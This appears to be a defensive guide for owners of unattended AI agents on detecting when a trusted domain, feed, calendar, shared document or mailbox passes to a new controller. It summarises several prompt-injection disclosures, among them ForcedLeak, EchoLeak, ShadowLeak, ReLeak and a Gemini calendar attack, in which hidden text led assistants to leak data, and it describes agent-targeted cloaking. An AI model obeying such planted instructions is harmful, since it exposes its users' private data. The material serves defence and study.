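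The number of affected sites is uncertain. WA SOC repeated Sansec's figure of more than 100,000. cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack* puts the number above 490,000 and says the lower figure was the maximum that a code search engine displayed by default. That explanation is plausible, but cside sells monitoring for third-party scripts and takes credit for the higher count. Both figures count websites that included the script, and only some of their visitors would have been redirected.

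Because of the delay, a few normal weeks after a sale are weak evidence of the buyer's intentions. An agent's owner therefore needs to decide again whether to trust a source that has changed hands, even if its content looks the same.

### Abandoned hosting

A company often gives a service, such as a statistics page, its own subdomain and adds a DNS record that points the subdomain to a cloud provider. If the company later shuts down the service but forgets to delete the record, the leftover is called a dangling record. Because providers reuse names and addresses, another customer may gain control of the name or address that the record points to.

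Only that one subdomain passes to someone else. The company still holds the domain, its main website works, and the forgotten DNS record is unchanged. The new holder can usually get a valid certificate for the subdomain. A program that polls it gets errors after the shutdown, perhaps for months, and then a page again. The domain's public registration record does not show the change because the registration is still the same.

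Bachu (2026) argues in *Dangling DNS*, an article published by the internet company Akamai, that AI agents make an old problem more serious because they can act on what such a page contains. Bachu describes a hypothetical case in which an agent opens a company subdomain, follows hidden instructions there and gives away internal information. Akamai sells a product that finds dangling records, but an allowlist with one of the broad entries described earlier would let an agent open such a page.

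A similar fault can expose a whole domain when its name-server settings depend on something the registrant no longer controls. *Risky BIZness* (Akiwate, Savage and colleagues, 2021) examined a weakness caused by how registrars managed name-server records. Over the years, outsiders had used it to take control of 163,000 domains they did not own.

Infoblox has studied another version, known as Sitting Ducks, in which a domain points to a name-server provider that no longer has a working account for it. Security MEA's *Infoblox Threat Intel Identifies New Malicious DNS Threat Actors* reports an estimate that over a million registered domains could be vulnerable on any given day. That estimate covers exposed domains, most of which may never be taken over, whereas the 163,000 had come under someone else's control.

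### Compromise

An intruder can control a source without owning it. In April 2026 someone posed as a member of the team behind eth.limo, a gateway that lets ordinary browsers open about two million sites with .eth names. ForkLog's *Eth.limo Regains Domain Control After easyDNS Breach* (2026) reports that the impostor started an account recovery at the registrar, easyDNS, got into the domain's settings and changed its name servers. The team later regained control.

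The registrant and creation date stayed the same throughout. A program that recorded the name servers could have detected the switch, but one that only fetched pages would have connected to wherever the new servers sent it. The intruder could have served it a copy of the real site or something else.

A stolen publishing login is even harder to notice, because the intruder can change the text without changing the name servers or hosting. If the intruder adds one paragraph to a long page, the change looks like an ordinary update to a polling program.

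A compromise often ends when the source's owner notices it and changes the passwords. The source may then be safe to read again, but the agent may already have acted on the intruder's text or copied it into its memory. The agent's owner needs to know when the compromise began and ended, and what the agent read in between.

### Feeds and calendar subscriptions

A feed is a file that a publisher updates and that programs fetch repeatedly. To subscribe, a program stores the feed's address and usually a list of the entries it has already handled. It requests the file at set intervals and processes anything new. Many programs also keep the date or version label of the last copy, so the server can reply that nothing has changed. The list and the label save work, but they do not identify the publisher.

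Once a user subscribes to a calendar, its publisher can add events without asking again. In late 2025, the security company Bitsight showed that these subscriptions can continue after the calendar's domain lapses. Its investigation, described by Rita and Falé in *The Hidden Dangers of Calendar Subscriptions*, began with a lapsed domain that had supplied German public and school holidays. Bitsight took over the domain and recorded the incoming requests, a method known as sinkholing. About 11,000 different internet addresses requested the calendar every day.

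Bitsight then found 347 more domains with similar requests, including calendars for the 2018 football World Cup and for Islamic dates. Together these domains received requests from roughly four million addresses a day. Bitsight did not send any events to the subscribers.

Bitsight's headline figures need some correction. It reports 390 domains, but the German calendar and the 347 others make 348. Adding the 60 it registered later in the investigation makes 408. The "4 million devices" are internet addresses. A phone that moves between networks can appear under several addresses in a day, and a whole office can share one. Apple devices contact the calendar's server directly, while Google fetches the file once for all its users, so the count leaves out an unknown number of people who subscribed through Google.

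Many of the subscriptions were also unwanted from the start. Bitsight's *Unsubscribed Doesn’t Mean Disconnected* stresses forgotten holiday, school and sports calendars, but Rita and Falé trace a large part of the traffic to scam networks that had tricked people into subscribing, so the four million is not a count of people whose trusted calendar had lapsed. The German holiday calendar is the clearest example of a trusted calendar that did lapse, and its 11,000 daily addresses show that programs keep polling long after the publisher has gone.

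An assistant that reads its owner's calendar would also read events from a lapsed subscription. Rita and Falé cite a demonstration by the security company SafeBreach in which instructions in a calendar invitation influenced Google's Gemini assistant. Google worked with the researchers and strengthened the model. SafeBreach sent its invitation to a chosen person. Rita and Falé suggest that a subscription could carry the same kind of text to many people at once, though they did not test this.

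### An expired destination: Salesforce Agentforce

A lapsed domain on an allowlist can also be dangerous. Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build AI agents that work on their customer records. In July 2025, the security company Noma found a way to get data out of Agentforce, which Noma named ForcedLeak and rated critical, at 9.4 out of 10. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's full disclosure.

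Noma put hidden instructions in the description field of an ordinary web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stored the instructions with the other customer data. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with that enquiry, the agent also followed the instructions and collected the email addresses of other potential customers.

Salesforce's pages could load images only from a list of domains, one of which had expired. Noma bought that domain for $5 and had the agent produce an image link that sent the stolen addresses there. The instruction to the agent came from the form, and Noma used the domain only to receive the data.

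Noma reported the problem on 28 July, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the main fix to 8 September, when Salesforce began blocking its agents from sending output to any address not on a trusted list. The public disclosure followed on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce also took back the expired domain. Noma demonstrated the leak in a test and did not report that anyone had used it against a real company.

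TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that each customer's administrators must now list every outside domain their agents need. This blocks unapproved addresses, but a domain on the new list can expire as the old one did.

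## How shared documents and mailboxes change hands

A shared document's address belongs to the platform that stores it, such as Google Docs or Notion, so the domain's records do not change when a stranger gains permission to edit the document. The same is true of a mailbox at a large email provider. The agent's owner has to check accounts and permissions to find out who can write to the agent.

### Who can edit a shared document

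The online shop's inventory lists the owner and two employees as the trusted people for its shared task document, but others may also be able to edit it.

A document's owner can change its permissions or delete it, and is often whoever created the file. If an employee created the task document in a personal account and then left the shop, that person still owns it and the shop cannot remove them. If the employee used a work account, an administrator can transfer its files to a colleague before closing it. The document can keep its address, so the agent would start following the colleague's instructions even though nobody had decided that it should.

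Other editors can also keep their access after they leave. Closing a former employee's work account doesn't remove a personal email address that a colleague once added to the document so the employee could work from home. Access through a group is harder to track, because anyone who later joins the group can edit the document even though its sharing list hasn't changed. If answers to a public web form automatically go into a spreadsheet that the agent reads, anyone who fills in the form can write to the agent.

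Many platforms can also let anyone with the link edit a document. The link then works like a shared password, and copies of it are probably in the agent's setup, logs and memory. Anyone who can read one of those copies could change the agent's instructions.

The shop can avoid most of these problems by keeping the document in an account that belongs to the business, naming each editor individually and turning off editing by link. The agent needs only read access. If it could edit the document, it might copy a stranger's text into its own instructions. Irregular warned of a similar risk with OpenClaw's checklist.

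### What edit histories and permission logs show

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current sharing settings | Who can edit the document now | Someone who had access last week and has since lost it |
| Edit history | What changed, when, and which account changed it | The real person behind the account, and the name of anyone who used an open link without signing in |
| Permission log | When someone added an editor, opened the link to the public or transferred ownership | New members of a group that already had access |

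Not everyone can see these records. On Google Docs, for example, only people who can edit a document can open its history, so an agent with read-only access cannot check who wrote it. The agent's owner should run that check from a separate account. Permission logs are usually open only to administrators of the organisation that holds the document, and platforms delete old entries. If the document belongs to a supplier, the agent's owner may have to ask the supplier who can edit it.

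Before each run, ordinary software can check any document that the agent follows as an instruction by comparing its current editors, and the account that made the last edit, with the names in the inventory. If the software finds an unfamiliar name, it keeps the document from the agent until a person has looked at it. This check would catch a forgotten link or a new editor, but not a stolen login, because the history would list the intruder's changes under the employee's name. The only sign may then be an edit at an odd hour or an instruction that nobody remembers writing.

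### Mailboxes that accept mail from anyone

For a mailbox, the agent's owner needs to know who can send mail to it, who now controls each trusted correspondent's address, and who controls the recovery address used to reset the agent's password.

The shop's customer mailbox has to accept mail from strangers. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger's message alone can misdirect an assistant. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw that the research group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An outsider's email could cause Copilot to leak confidential data when an employee later asked it for help, even if the employee clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025.

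Two similar cases that year involved OpenAI's ChatGPT. In August the security company Zenity presented a group of attacks called AgentFlayer. In one of them, a document from an outsider made ChatGPT leak secret keys from the user's connected Google Drive. OpenAI introduced a countermeasure after Zenity reported the problem. In September another security company, Radware, disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw that let an email make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out personal data from a connected Gmail account. OpenAI had already fixed it.

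On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more ways an email could make Copilot leak data, despite Microsoft's earlier repairs. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) explains that the victim did not have to open the email, because an ordinary request to Copilot was enough to start the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Simonovich's employer, the security company Cato Networks, knew of no attacks on real victims.

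Criminals have started to try the same approach. Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The finding doesn't show how often the assistants followed those instructions.

None of these cases required a change of owner, because anyone could already write to the channel. Checking who held the mailbox would not have prevented them, so the owner of an agent that reads public mail has to limit what a message can trigger. In the email cases, a user had first asked the assistant to do something. An unattended agent reads its mail on a timer, so an attacker would not have to wait for a user's request.

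### When a trusted correspondent's address changes hands

Some agents accept instructions only from a few named email addresses. This keeps most strangers out, but one of those addresses can pass to somebody else. A company may give a former employee's address to a new employee, and an email provider may close an unused account and let another customer register the same address.

When a domain lapses and someone else registers it, the new registrant can recreate any email address on it and receive whatever people and programs send there. Messages from before the lapse stay on the old server, but the new registrant can write to the agent from an address the agent trusts.

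The agent may also keep sending private information to the old address. Hupkens and Hodzelmans (2020), in *Analysis on MX-record queries of non-existent domains*, describe how whistleblowers registered a domain that a Dutch child-protection organisation had let lapse. An automated system was still sending reports there, and the whistleblowers received 3,278 case files on 2,702 children. An agent that emails a report every night could make the same mistake.

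The largest measurement of this problem comes from the Netherlands, where SIDN, the registry for .nl domains, built a system that looks for signs of mail to recently deleted domains and warns their former registrants. Wullink, Müller and Moura's *LEMMINGS* reports that the system processed 587,778 deletions over eight and a half months from April 2022 and sent warnings about 54,410 of the domains, or roughly 9%.

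The system counts lookups of a domain's mail server, which a sender's computer normally makes before it delivers a message, without observing any mail. Spammers and scanners make these lookups too, so the researchers filtered out about 75% of the 106 million they recorded. The 54,410 domains probably still attracted genuine mail, but nobody confirmed that they did.

In a small experiment, Hupkens and Hodzelmans registered 30 .nl domains, 13 of which had expired, and collected the mail that arrived over 14 days. Six domains received sensitive messages. One was an expired domain that had belonged to a law practice, and the other five were misspellings of names in use. Thirteen expired domains are too few to estimate how often such domains receive sensitive mail, particularly since the researchers chose names that looked likely to receive private mail. Two of the 30 domains attracted more than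 13,000 mail-server requests each but received only the researchers' own test message, so a domain can attract many requests without receiving other mail.

Strangers re-registered 28% of the domains that SIDN had warned about, compared with 16% of the others. In the highest risk category, half of the re-registrations came within 55 minutes of release. About 40% of the re-registered domains that SIDN had warned about later had a working mail server. Combined with the 28% re-registration rate, this suggests that roughly one warned domain in nine had a new holder who could receive mail. Many of those holders may only have wanted an address for their own business.

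The warnings had a small effect. Former registrants restored 0.65% of the domains they were warned about and 0.14% of the rest, although the warned domains were probably also more valuable to them. SIDN Labs acknowledges in its *Tech report* that it is hard to prove the system has prevented any leaks.

The agent's owner cannot count on a former correspondent to keep a domain, and the correspondent may not control its renewal. SIDN's *Study finds half of care-sector domain names have administrative issues* covers about 2,900 domains that Dutch care organisations use. Nearly one in three was registered to someone other than the organisation that used it.

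Messages to an expired domain normally bounce in the weeks before the domain is released, which can give an early warning. If a message to a trusted address bounces, the agent's software should report it to a person and stop accepting instructions from that address until somebody has reached the correspondent another way, such as by telephone. An agent that writes to the address only a few times a year can easily miss the warning, because its next message may arrive after a new registrant has set up a mail server.

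### What sender authentication proves

Email providers use three checks to detect forged senders. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's registrant publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key in the domain's public records. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain in the address that the reader sees, and the registrant can ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

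After a domain changes hands, the new registrant controls all of these records and can list their own server and publish their own key. Their mail will then pass every check. Like a web certificate, a pass is evidence only about whoever controls the domain now.

The checks also verify domains, not people. If an email provider gives an old address to a new customer, that customer's mail passes. Mail from an intruder with a stolen password passes too. Even a message from the right person may contain someone else's words. If a trusted employee forwards a customer's complaint, the agent receives the customer's text in a message that passes all three checks.

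An agent's owner should still require email authentication checks, because otherwise a stranger could put a trusted address on a message without taking control of anything. A new signing key or sending server can be a reason to ask the correspondent what has changed, but most such changes will be harmless because companies often replace keys and switch providers.

DMARC adds another address that can lapse, because registrants can name a mailbox to receive reports about their domain's mail. thenote.app summarises an account by someone who registered a lapsed domain that organisations were still using to receive these reports. The new registrant began to receive reports about 86 domains, 56 of which belonged to the Toro Company. The reports list the servers that send a domain's mail and whether the checks passed, but do not contain the messages. This leak is therefore much less serious than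 the Dutch one, but an owner who uses DMARC should still add the reporting address to the inventory.

### Asking for delivery only to the same owner

Mills and Kucherawy's *The Require-Recipient-Valid-Since Header Field and SMTP Service Extension* (RFC 7293, July 2014) is an internet standard for handling email to reassigned addresses. It lets a sender attach a date to a message and ask the receiving server to deliver it only if the address has had the same owner since then.

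Suppose the shop's agent emails a stock order every night to jan@example.com, an address that a clerk at the wholesaler confirmed on 3 March 2025. The clerk leaves, and on 1 September 2026 the wholesaler gives the address to a new employee who is also called Jan. The next order goes through these steps:

1. The shop's mail server connects to the wholesaler's, which announces that it supports the extension with the keyword RRVS.
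2. The shop's server names the recipient and adds "RRVS=2025-03-03T09:00:00Z", the time at which the clerk confirmed the address.
3. The wholesaler's server looks up when the current holder received the address and finds the date in September 2026.
4. Because this is later than the date in the request, the server refuses the recipient with error code 550 before the shop's server has sent the text of the order.

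If the first Jan had kept the address throughout, the order would have arrived as usual. If a server along the way does not support the extension, the message is returned to the sender by default, unless the sender has chosen to have it delivered anyway.

The standard works less well for a domain that has changed hands. A new registrant usually has no record of who held each address before, so Mills and Kucherawy expect the ownership check to return "unknown", and the receiving server's operator then decides what to do with the message. Because the extension is only a request, a hostile registrant would simply accept the message. The extension protects the sender when the receiving provider is honest and keeps good records.

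Receiving servers also ignore the date for shared role addresses such as sales or support, which many businesses give to their customers. The date protects only the mail that an agent sends, so it cannot show whether an incoming instruction comes from the same person as last year. A refusal can still help with incoming mail. Mills and Kucherawy suggest that a mailing list could remove a subscriber whose address fails the test, and an agent's owner could remove a trusted sender for the same reason.

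There is little public evidence of adoption. Mills worked at Yahoo and Kucherawy at Facebook, and the two companies used the method to stop Facebook's password resets from reaching the new holders of recycled Yahoo addresses. Vijayan (2014) reported in October of that year that the standard was under review for wider use. In *Request for feedback on Require-Recipient-Valid-Since (RFC 7293)*, Galaganov (2023) asked users of Exim, a widely used mail server program, whether they wanted the extension. Galaganov was adding support for it to a private version of Exim and knew that Facebook used the extension when sending mail. The agent's owner should therefore assume that a correspondent's server lacks the extension unless it announces the keyword.

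### The agent's own accounts

An unattended agent often has its own accounts for email, documents and other services. Anyone who can use the recovery address to reset the password to one of these accounts can read what the agent reads there and may be able to change its instructions directly. The recovery address therefore needs as much care as the account itself. It often belongs to the employee or contractor who set the agent up, and it may be on a domain that nobody uses any more.

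Someone who buys a lapsed domain can get into accounts tied to it even without resetting a password. *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, published in early 2025 by Ayrey of Truffle Security, describes buying the domain of one failed start-up. Ayrey could then get into former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and into personnel systems that held tax documents and social security numbers, but could not read the old email.

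The weakness lies in how services use the "Sign in with Google" button. When someone presses it, Google sends the service their email address and their organisation's domain. If the service identifies users by these two details alone, it cannot distinguish the former employee's account from one recreated by the domain's new registrant.

A domain's new owner may also gain access to a document that the agent reads. Suppose the shop made a supplier's employee an editor of its task document, and the supplier later closed and let its domain lapse. Whoever registers the domain next might be able to sign in as that employee and edit the document, and the sharing list would still show the same address.

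Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale and estimated that over 10 million accounts were at risk. The test on one domain shows that the problem is real, but the total is a rough guess. It assumes ten employees per start-up and ten services per employee, and it counts every start-up, although by Ayrey's own figures only about half use Google for their email.

Google and Ayrey disagreed about who should fix the problem. Google also sends services an identifier called "sub", which is meant to stay the same for one account and would differ for a recreated one. In *Google OAuth flaw exposes millions to data breach risk*, a Google spokesperson told Candid.Technology that services should use this identifier and that customers should close out their domains properly. Ayrey replied that services could not rely on the identifier. He quoted an unnamed engineer at a large technology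 company who had seen it change in about 0.04% of logins, affecting hundreds of users in a week.

Ayrey's conclusion that services could not protect themselves until Google added new identifiers seems too strong. A service could ask the few users whose identifier had changed for a second proof of identity, much as Ayrey recommends for password resets. Google declined to act in October 2024, then reopened the case that December, paid Ayrey $1,337 and said it was working on a fix.

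The agent's owner cannot see how each service identifies its users, but can remove most of the risk. The recovery address should be on a domain that the owner's organisation holds and renews, in a mailbox that at least two current employees can open. The account should also require a second factor, such as a security key, before anyone can reset its password. When a supplier closes, the owner should remove the supplier's staff from every shared document and list of trusted senders. Before the organisation gives up a domain, it should move or close every account that uses an address on it, including its agents' accounts.

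## Reading public records for signs of a new owner

Anyone can look up a web address's registration, name servers and certificates without asking the person who runs the site. An agent's owner can save these details when they begin to trust a source, and have a program compare them with the current ones before each run. No public record directly shows whether the same party is still in charge. The records list events, such as a new registration or a new server, that often accompany a change of control but can also have innocent causes.

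The table shows whether each kind of change usually leaves a given sign. The entries are judgements based on how each kind of change works, not measured rates.

| Sign | Expiry and re-registration | Auction before deletion | Sale | Abandoned hosting | Hijacked domain settings | Stolen publishing login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New creation date | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Redemption or pending-delete status | Yes, beforehand | No | No | No | No | No |
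| New "last changed" date | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | No | Usually | No |
| Different registrar | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| New name servers | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | No | Usually | No |
| New server address | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Unexpected certificate | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | No |
| New content or language | Usually | Usually | Sometimes, often later | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |

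No outside record can reveal a stolen publishing login, and a sale can be just as quiet if the buyer acquires the whole company.

### Registration events in RDAP

The Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) provides a domain's public registration record in machine-readable form. For generic endings such as .com, it replaced an older service, WHOIS, in January 2025. A notice on the mailing list of DNS-OARC (2025), an association of domain name system operators, recommends ICANN's free lookup page and command-line program, which are enough to try a query by hand.

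An RDAP reply lists dated events. Their names can be misleading, so it is important to check the definitions in the technical standard, IETF's *RDAP JSON Responses* (2021), and in ICANN's rules.

| Event | What it means | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| registration | Someone created the current registration on this date | Treating an old date as proof of the same owner, although auctions and sales keep it |
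| expiration | The registration is due to end on this date | Relying on the registry's date, which moves forward automatically even if nobody has paid |
| last changed | Someone last edited the record on this date | Assuming a new owner, when a renewal or a new phone number can have the same effect |
| transfer | The domain moved from one registrar to another | Reading it as a change of owner |
| last update of RDAP database | The database was current at this time | Confusing it with "last changed" and raising an alarm at every check |

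The standard also defines a "reinstantiation" event for a name that someone registers again after its removal. This event would be ideal for an agent's owner, but ICANN's *RDAP Response Profile* (2022), a draft of the rules for generic endings, requires only the registration and expiration events and the time of the database's last update. A program should therefore compare the registration date with the saved one rather than wait for a reinstantiation event.

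Registries and registrars both answer RDAP queries, and both are worth checking. The registry is the better source for a domain's status, because ICANN does not require registrars to update their copy constantly, but the registrar is better for the expiry date. If the shop's wholesaler lets its .com name expire on 1 March 2027, the registry's expiry date will move to 2028, while the registrar's should stay in 2027 until the wholesaler pays.

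The first warning is therefore a registrar expiry date that has passed. The status changes to redemption on 15 April, 35 days before a stranger can register the name. If the registrar auctions the name first, the redemption status never appears.

Some RDAP queries will return incomplete data or no data. Some country-code endings have no RDAP service, and in December 2024, ICANN (2024) told registries and registrars that compliance with the RDAP rules was "still very low". Compliance may have improved since, but a program should record a failed query as "unknown" and not as "no change".

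### How the Python Package Index checks for lapsed domains

The Python Package Index (PyPI) has checked its users' email domains since 2025, because someone who registers a lapsed domain could reset the user's password and take over the account that publishes a package. This happened to a package called ctx in May 2022 (Willison, 2025).

PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes how PyPI queries a status service run by Domainr, part of the internet company Fastly. After a first bulk check in April 2025, PyPI began a daily job that looks up every email domain not checked in the past 30 days. If a domain has entered the redemption period, PyPI marks its email addresses as unverified and stops sending password resets to them.

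By 18 August PyPI had done this to over 1,800 addresses. About 1,500 were in the initial batch in early June, and routine checks added roughly 300 over the next ten weeks. The total counts addresses on lapsing domains, not attempted thefts. Many of the accounts may have had a second factor, which PyPI requires for any account active since the start of 2024.

With checks every 30 days, at least one should fall within the 35 days that a domain on ICANN's timetable spends in redemption and pending deletion. A country-code domain whose registry skips redemption could pass to a stranger between two checks. If an agent follows a few hundred sources, its owner can avoid most of this risk by checking them daily.

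PyPI acknowledges that it does not detect a transfer without an expiry, because it assumes both parties agreed to it. That assumption is reasonable for an email account but not for an agent's source. Polyfill.io's seller and buyer also agreed, and the websites that relied on the script still received malware. PyPI's check would also miss a domain sold at auction before redemption, abandoned hosting, and stolen logins.

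The response suits an uncertain signal because it is easy to reverse. If the old registrant renews the domain, they can verify the address again with no loss to the account. An agent's owner can likewise stop the agent from reading a source as soon as its domain enters redemption, without first proving that anyone intends harm.

### Why the record rarely names the owner

In May 2018 ICANN changed its rules to comply with the European Union's data protection law, and much of the personal information in registration records was no longer public. ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) now sets the rules for generic domain endings. A registrar that withholds personal data must leave out the registrant's name, street, postal code and phone number. The country and any state or province stay public. The registrar must show an organisation's name if the registrant agrees, and may leave it out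 otherwise.

Registrars may withhold a registrant's details even where no law requires it, as long as they have a reasonable commercial purpose. They do not have to check whether the registrant is a company or a private person. A missing name is therefore normal, and the agent's owner cannot infer anything from it about the registrant's intentions.

Many registrants also use a proxy service, which replaces their details in the record with its own. The contact details can stay the same after a sale if the domain's seller and buyer use the same service. Every contact field may also change without a sale, when an existing owner starts using a proxy. A change of country is one of the few remaining clues about the registrant, but the new country may only be the proxy's.

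An agent's owner can ask the registrar for the withheld details. The registrar must acknowledge a properly completed request within two business days and normally answer within another 30 days, but it may refuse if it gives reasons. An agent that runs every night could read the source about 30 times while its owner waits for an answer. ICANN has also written a 24-hour procedure for emergencies, but only police and similar authorities will be able to use it, and it will not take effect until ICANN can authenticate them.

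It is usually quicker to ask the trusted party whether they still run the site, using a phone number or other contact saved earlier. The email address or web form in the registration record is unsuitable because it reaches the current registrant, who may be the new owner.

### Name servers and hosting

A program can look up a domain's name servers and IP address almost instantly, and those lookups would have been enough to expose the eth.limo hijack.

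Innocent changes are common, because companies switch providers and large hosting services move sites among many addresses. An agent's owner can avoid some false alarms by recording which company operates the server instead of the server's exact address. But the program then misses a newcomer who uses the same company, as can happen with abandoned hosting.

The name servers can also depend on a domain that lapses. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) describes how Benedictine University used another organisation's machines as backup name servers. That organisation's domain expired in 2012, and a search-marketing company bought it. The backup servers then directed the university's traffic to an advertising site.

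The university's other name servers still returned the right answer, so the fault was intermittent and never caused the complete outage that normally reveals an expired domain. The university's own registration had not changed either. A program should therefore query each name server separately and check the registrations of the domains those servers use.

### What Domain-Z measured

Lever and colleagues, who introduced the term residual trust, collected 179 million domains that expired between November 2008 and July 2015. They then looked for these domains on eight public blacklists and in records of the domains that malware had contacted.

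Lever and colleagues found 27,758 domains that appeared on a blacklist only after they had expired, which was 8.7% of the blacklisted domains in the study. Malware contacted another, partly overlapping group of 238,279 domains only after they had expired. Together, the two groups contain 263,847 domains, or about 0.15% of those that expired. The researchers treat contact with malware as an indicator, not proof, because malware can also contact harmless sites.

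The true rate could still be higher, because only 1.4% of the domains that malware contacted after expiry ever appeared on a blacklist. Infoblox warned in 2026 that a domain first registered ten years ago can keep reputation signals from its long history after a stranger acquires it. A clean blacklist result and a good reputation score are therefore weak evidence that a source still has the same owner.

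Abuse can begin long after a domain changes owner, or within days. The study's results put the average gap between expiry and blacklisting at 692 days, although its discussion mentions about a year. Malware contacted one domain six days after a new registrant appeared in its record. Lever and colleagues recommend continuing to watch a domain after a change until it is clear whether the new owner can be trusted.

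They also built a method called Alembic, which estimates when a domain changed owners without using registration records. It relies on passive DNS data, which are stored observations of past domain lookups. For each candidate date, Alembic compares the lookups before and after it and calculates three scores, each between 0 and 1:

1. The infrastructure score measures how much the set of server addresses changed. It is 1 minus the number of addresses common to both periods, divided by the number seen in either.
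2. The volume score measures whether the number of lookups changed. It is 1 minus the p-value of a t-test, a standard statistical comparison of two averages.
3. The administration score uses the domain's "start of authority" record, which contains its main name server and an administrator's email address. Each contributes up to half a point.

Suppose the wholesaler's domain used servers A and B before a certain date, and B and C after it. One of the three servers was used in both periods, so the infrastructure score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the t-test gives a p-value of 0.04, the volume score is 0.96. If the main name server changed but the administrator's address did not, the administration score is 0.5. The total is 2.13 out of 3. Alembic then ranks the dates by their totals.

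The method assumes that a buyer rarely gets the old server address and name servers along with the domain. This assumption is less convincing when the old and new owners use the same large hosting service. The volume score is also noisy, because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed. An unchanged domain should therefore average about 0.5 on this score alone.

Lever and colleagues calculated 764,681 Alembic scores for 11,564 domains and compared them with 17,838 ownership changes known from archived registration records. Only 4,543 of the changes, or 25.5%, fell within a period for which Alembic had enough lookups to calculate a score. This figure shows how often Alembic had enough data to detect a change, but not how often its ranking was right or how often it raised false alarms. The test also used only domains that had expired and had some link to abuse, so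 the results may not apply to ordinary sources.

Alembic was meant for very large numbers of domains, at a time when a registry might allow a single machine fewer than 1,000 WHOIS queries a day. The owner of an agent that follows 500 sources can usually query the registration records directly, which is simpler and more informative. The owner can still use Alembic's idea that several kinds of change around the same date are stronger evidence than one.

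Later work has paid more attention to automatic visitors. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) includes scheduled processes, such as system updates, among the clients that may go on trusting a re-registered domain. Unattended agents may also keep trusting a domain after its owner changes.

### Certificates in public logs

Major browsers accept a new certificate only if its issuer has submitted it to public logs, so almost every certificate for a public website appears there. Anyone can search these logs by domain name, and monitoring services can send an alert when a new certificate appears.

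A stranger who re-registers a lapsed domain normally needs a new certificate to offer an HTTPS connection, because the previous owner has the old one's secret key. The new certificate will usually be publicly searchable within a day or so. The same applies when a stranger takes over a forgotten subdomain on abandoned hosting, where the certificate may be the only public record that changes.

A new certificate is an unreliable sign of a new owner because legitimate sites also get them all the time. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten certificates' maximum lifetime in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

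Many sites already renew their certificates about every 60 days. At that rate, 500 sources would produce about 3,000 new certificates a year, and an alarm for each one would be useless. Better signs to look for are an issuer the site has not used before, a certificate issued long before the old one was due to expire, or the first new certificate after a gap.

Even these signs can be misleading. A site may change its certificate issuer when it switches hosting companies, while a new owner may use the same issuer as the old one. A source that the agent reads over an unencrypted connection may have no certificate at all.

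### Changes in the page

A program can compare each new copy of a page with the last copy a person accepted. It can check the language, the title, how much of the text is unchanged and the outside domains the page links to. For a price feed, it can check the number of products and how many prices have moved sharply. These checks easily catch a for-sale notice or a casino advert. They may miss one altered sentence or a faithful copy of the old site, and an ordinary redesign can trigger a false alarm.

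The comparison is useful only if the program gets the same page as the agent. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes three ways a site can serve agents and people different pages. In reduction, the agent gets a shorter version of the page people see. In substitution, it gets different content, such as different prices. In augmentation, it gets the page people see with extra text, which may be visible or hidden.

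When a site shows agents less text than it shows people, the reason is often innocent, since some publishers don't want AI companies to use their articles. Unexplained extra text for agents is more suspicious, particularly if it contains instructions.

The page a server sends can also depend on the visitor's device. Ahmed reported that Manifold Security saw the scam redirects from placeholder domains on macOS, so a monitoring program on a Linux server might have received a harmless page. Instructions can also appear outside the visible text. Antipov mentions researchers who placed instructions in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page.

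The check is most reliable if the program downloads the page only once, in the way the agent normally would. The program saves the complete response, checks it and gives that same copy to the agent, so the site can't send a clean page to the program and a different one to the agent. A second download through an ordinary browser on another network can reveal cloaking, but local prices, adverts and consent notices will also cause differences.

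This doesn't work if the AI provider fetches pages on its own servers. The agent's owner can either replace the provider's fetching tool with their own or compare the text in the agent's tool log afterwards. The comparison may reveal a problem, but only after the agent has read the page.

### How many alarms are real

Changes of control are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the check is fairly good. Suppose an agent follows 500 sources and five change hands in a year. The check raises an alarm for four of those five and for 10% of the other 495, which is 49.5 on average. Of the 53.5 alarms, four are real, or about 7%.

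Now suppose the owner adds a second signal that also catches 80% of real changes and also goes off for 10% of unchanged sources.

| When the alarm goes off | Real changes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 4 | 49.5 | 7% |
| Both signals, if independent | 3.2 | 5 | 39% |
| Both signals, if half the first signal's false alarms also set off the second | 3.2 | 24.8 | 11% |
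| Either signal, if independent | 4.8 | 94 | 5% |

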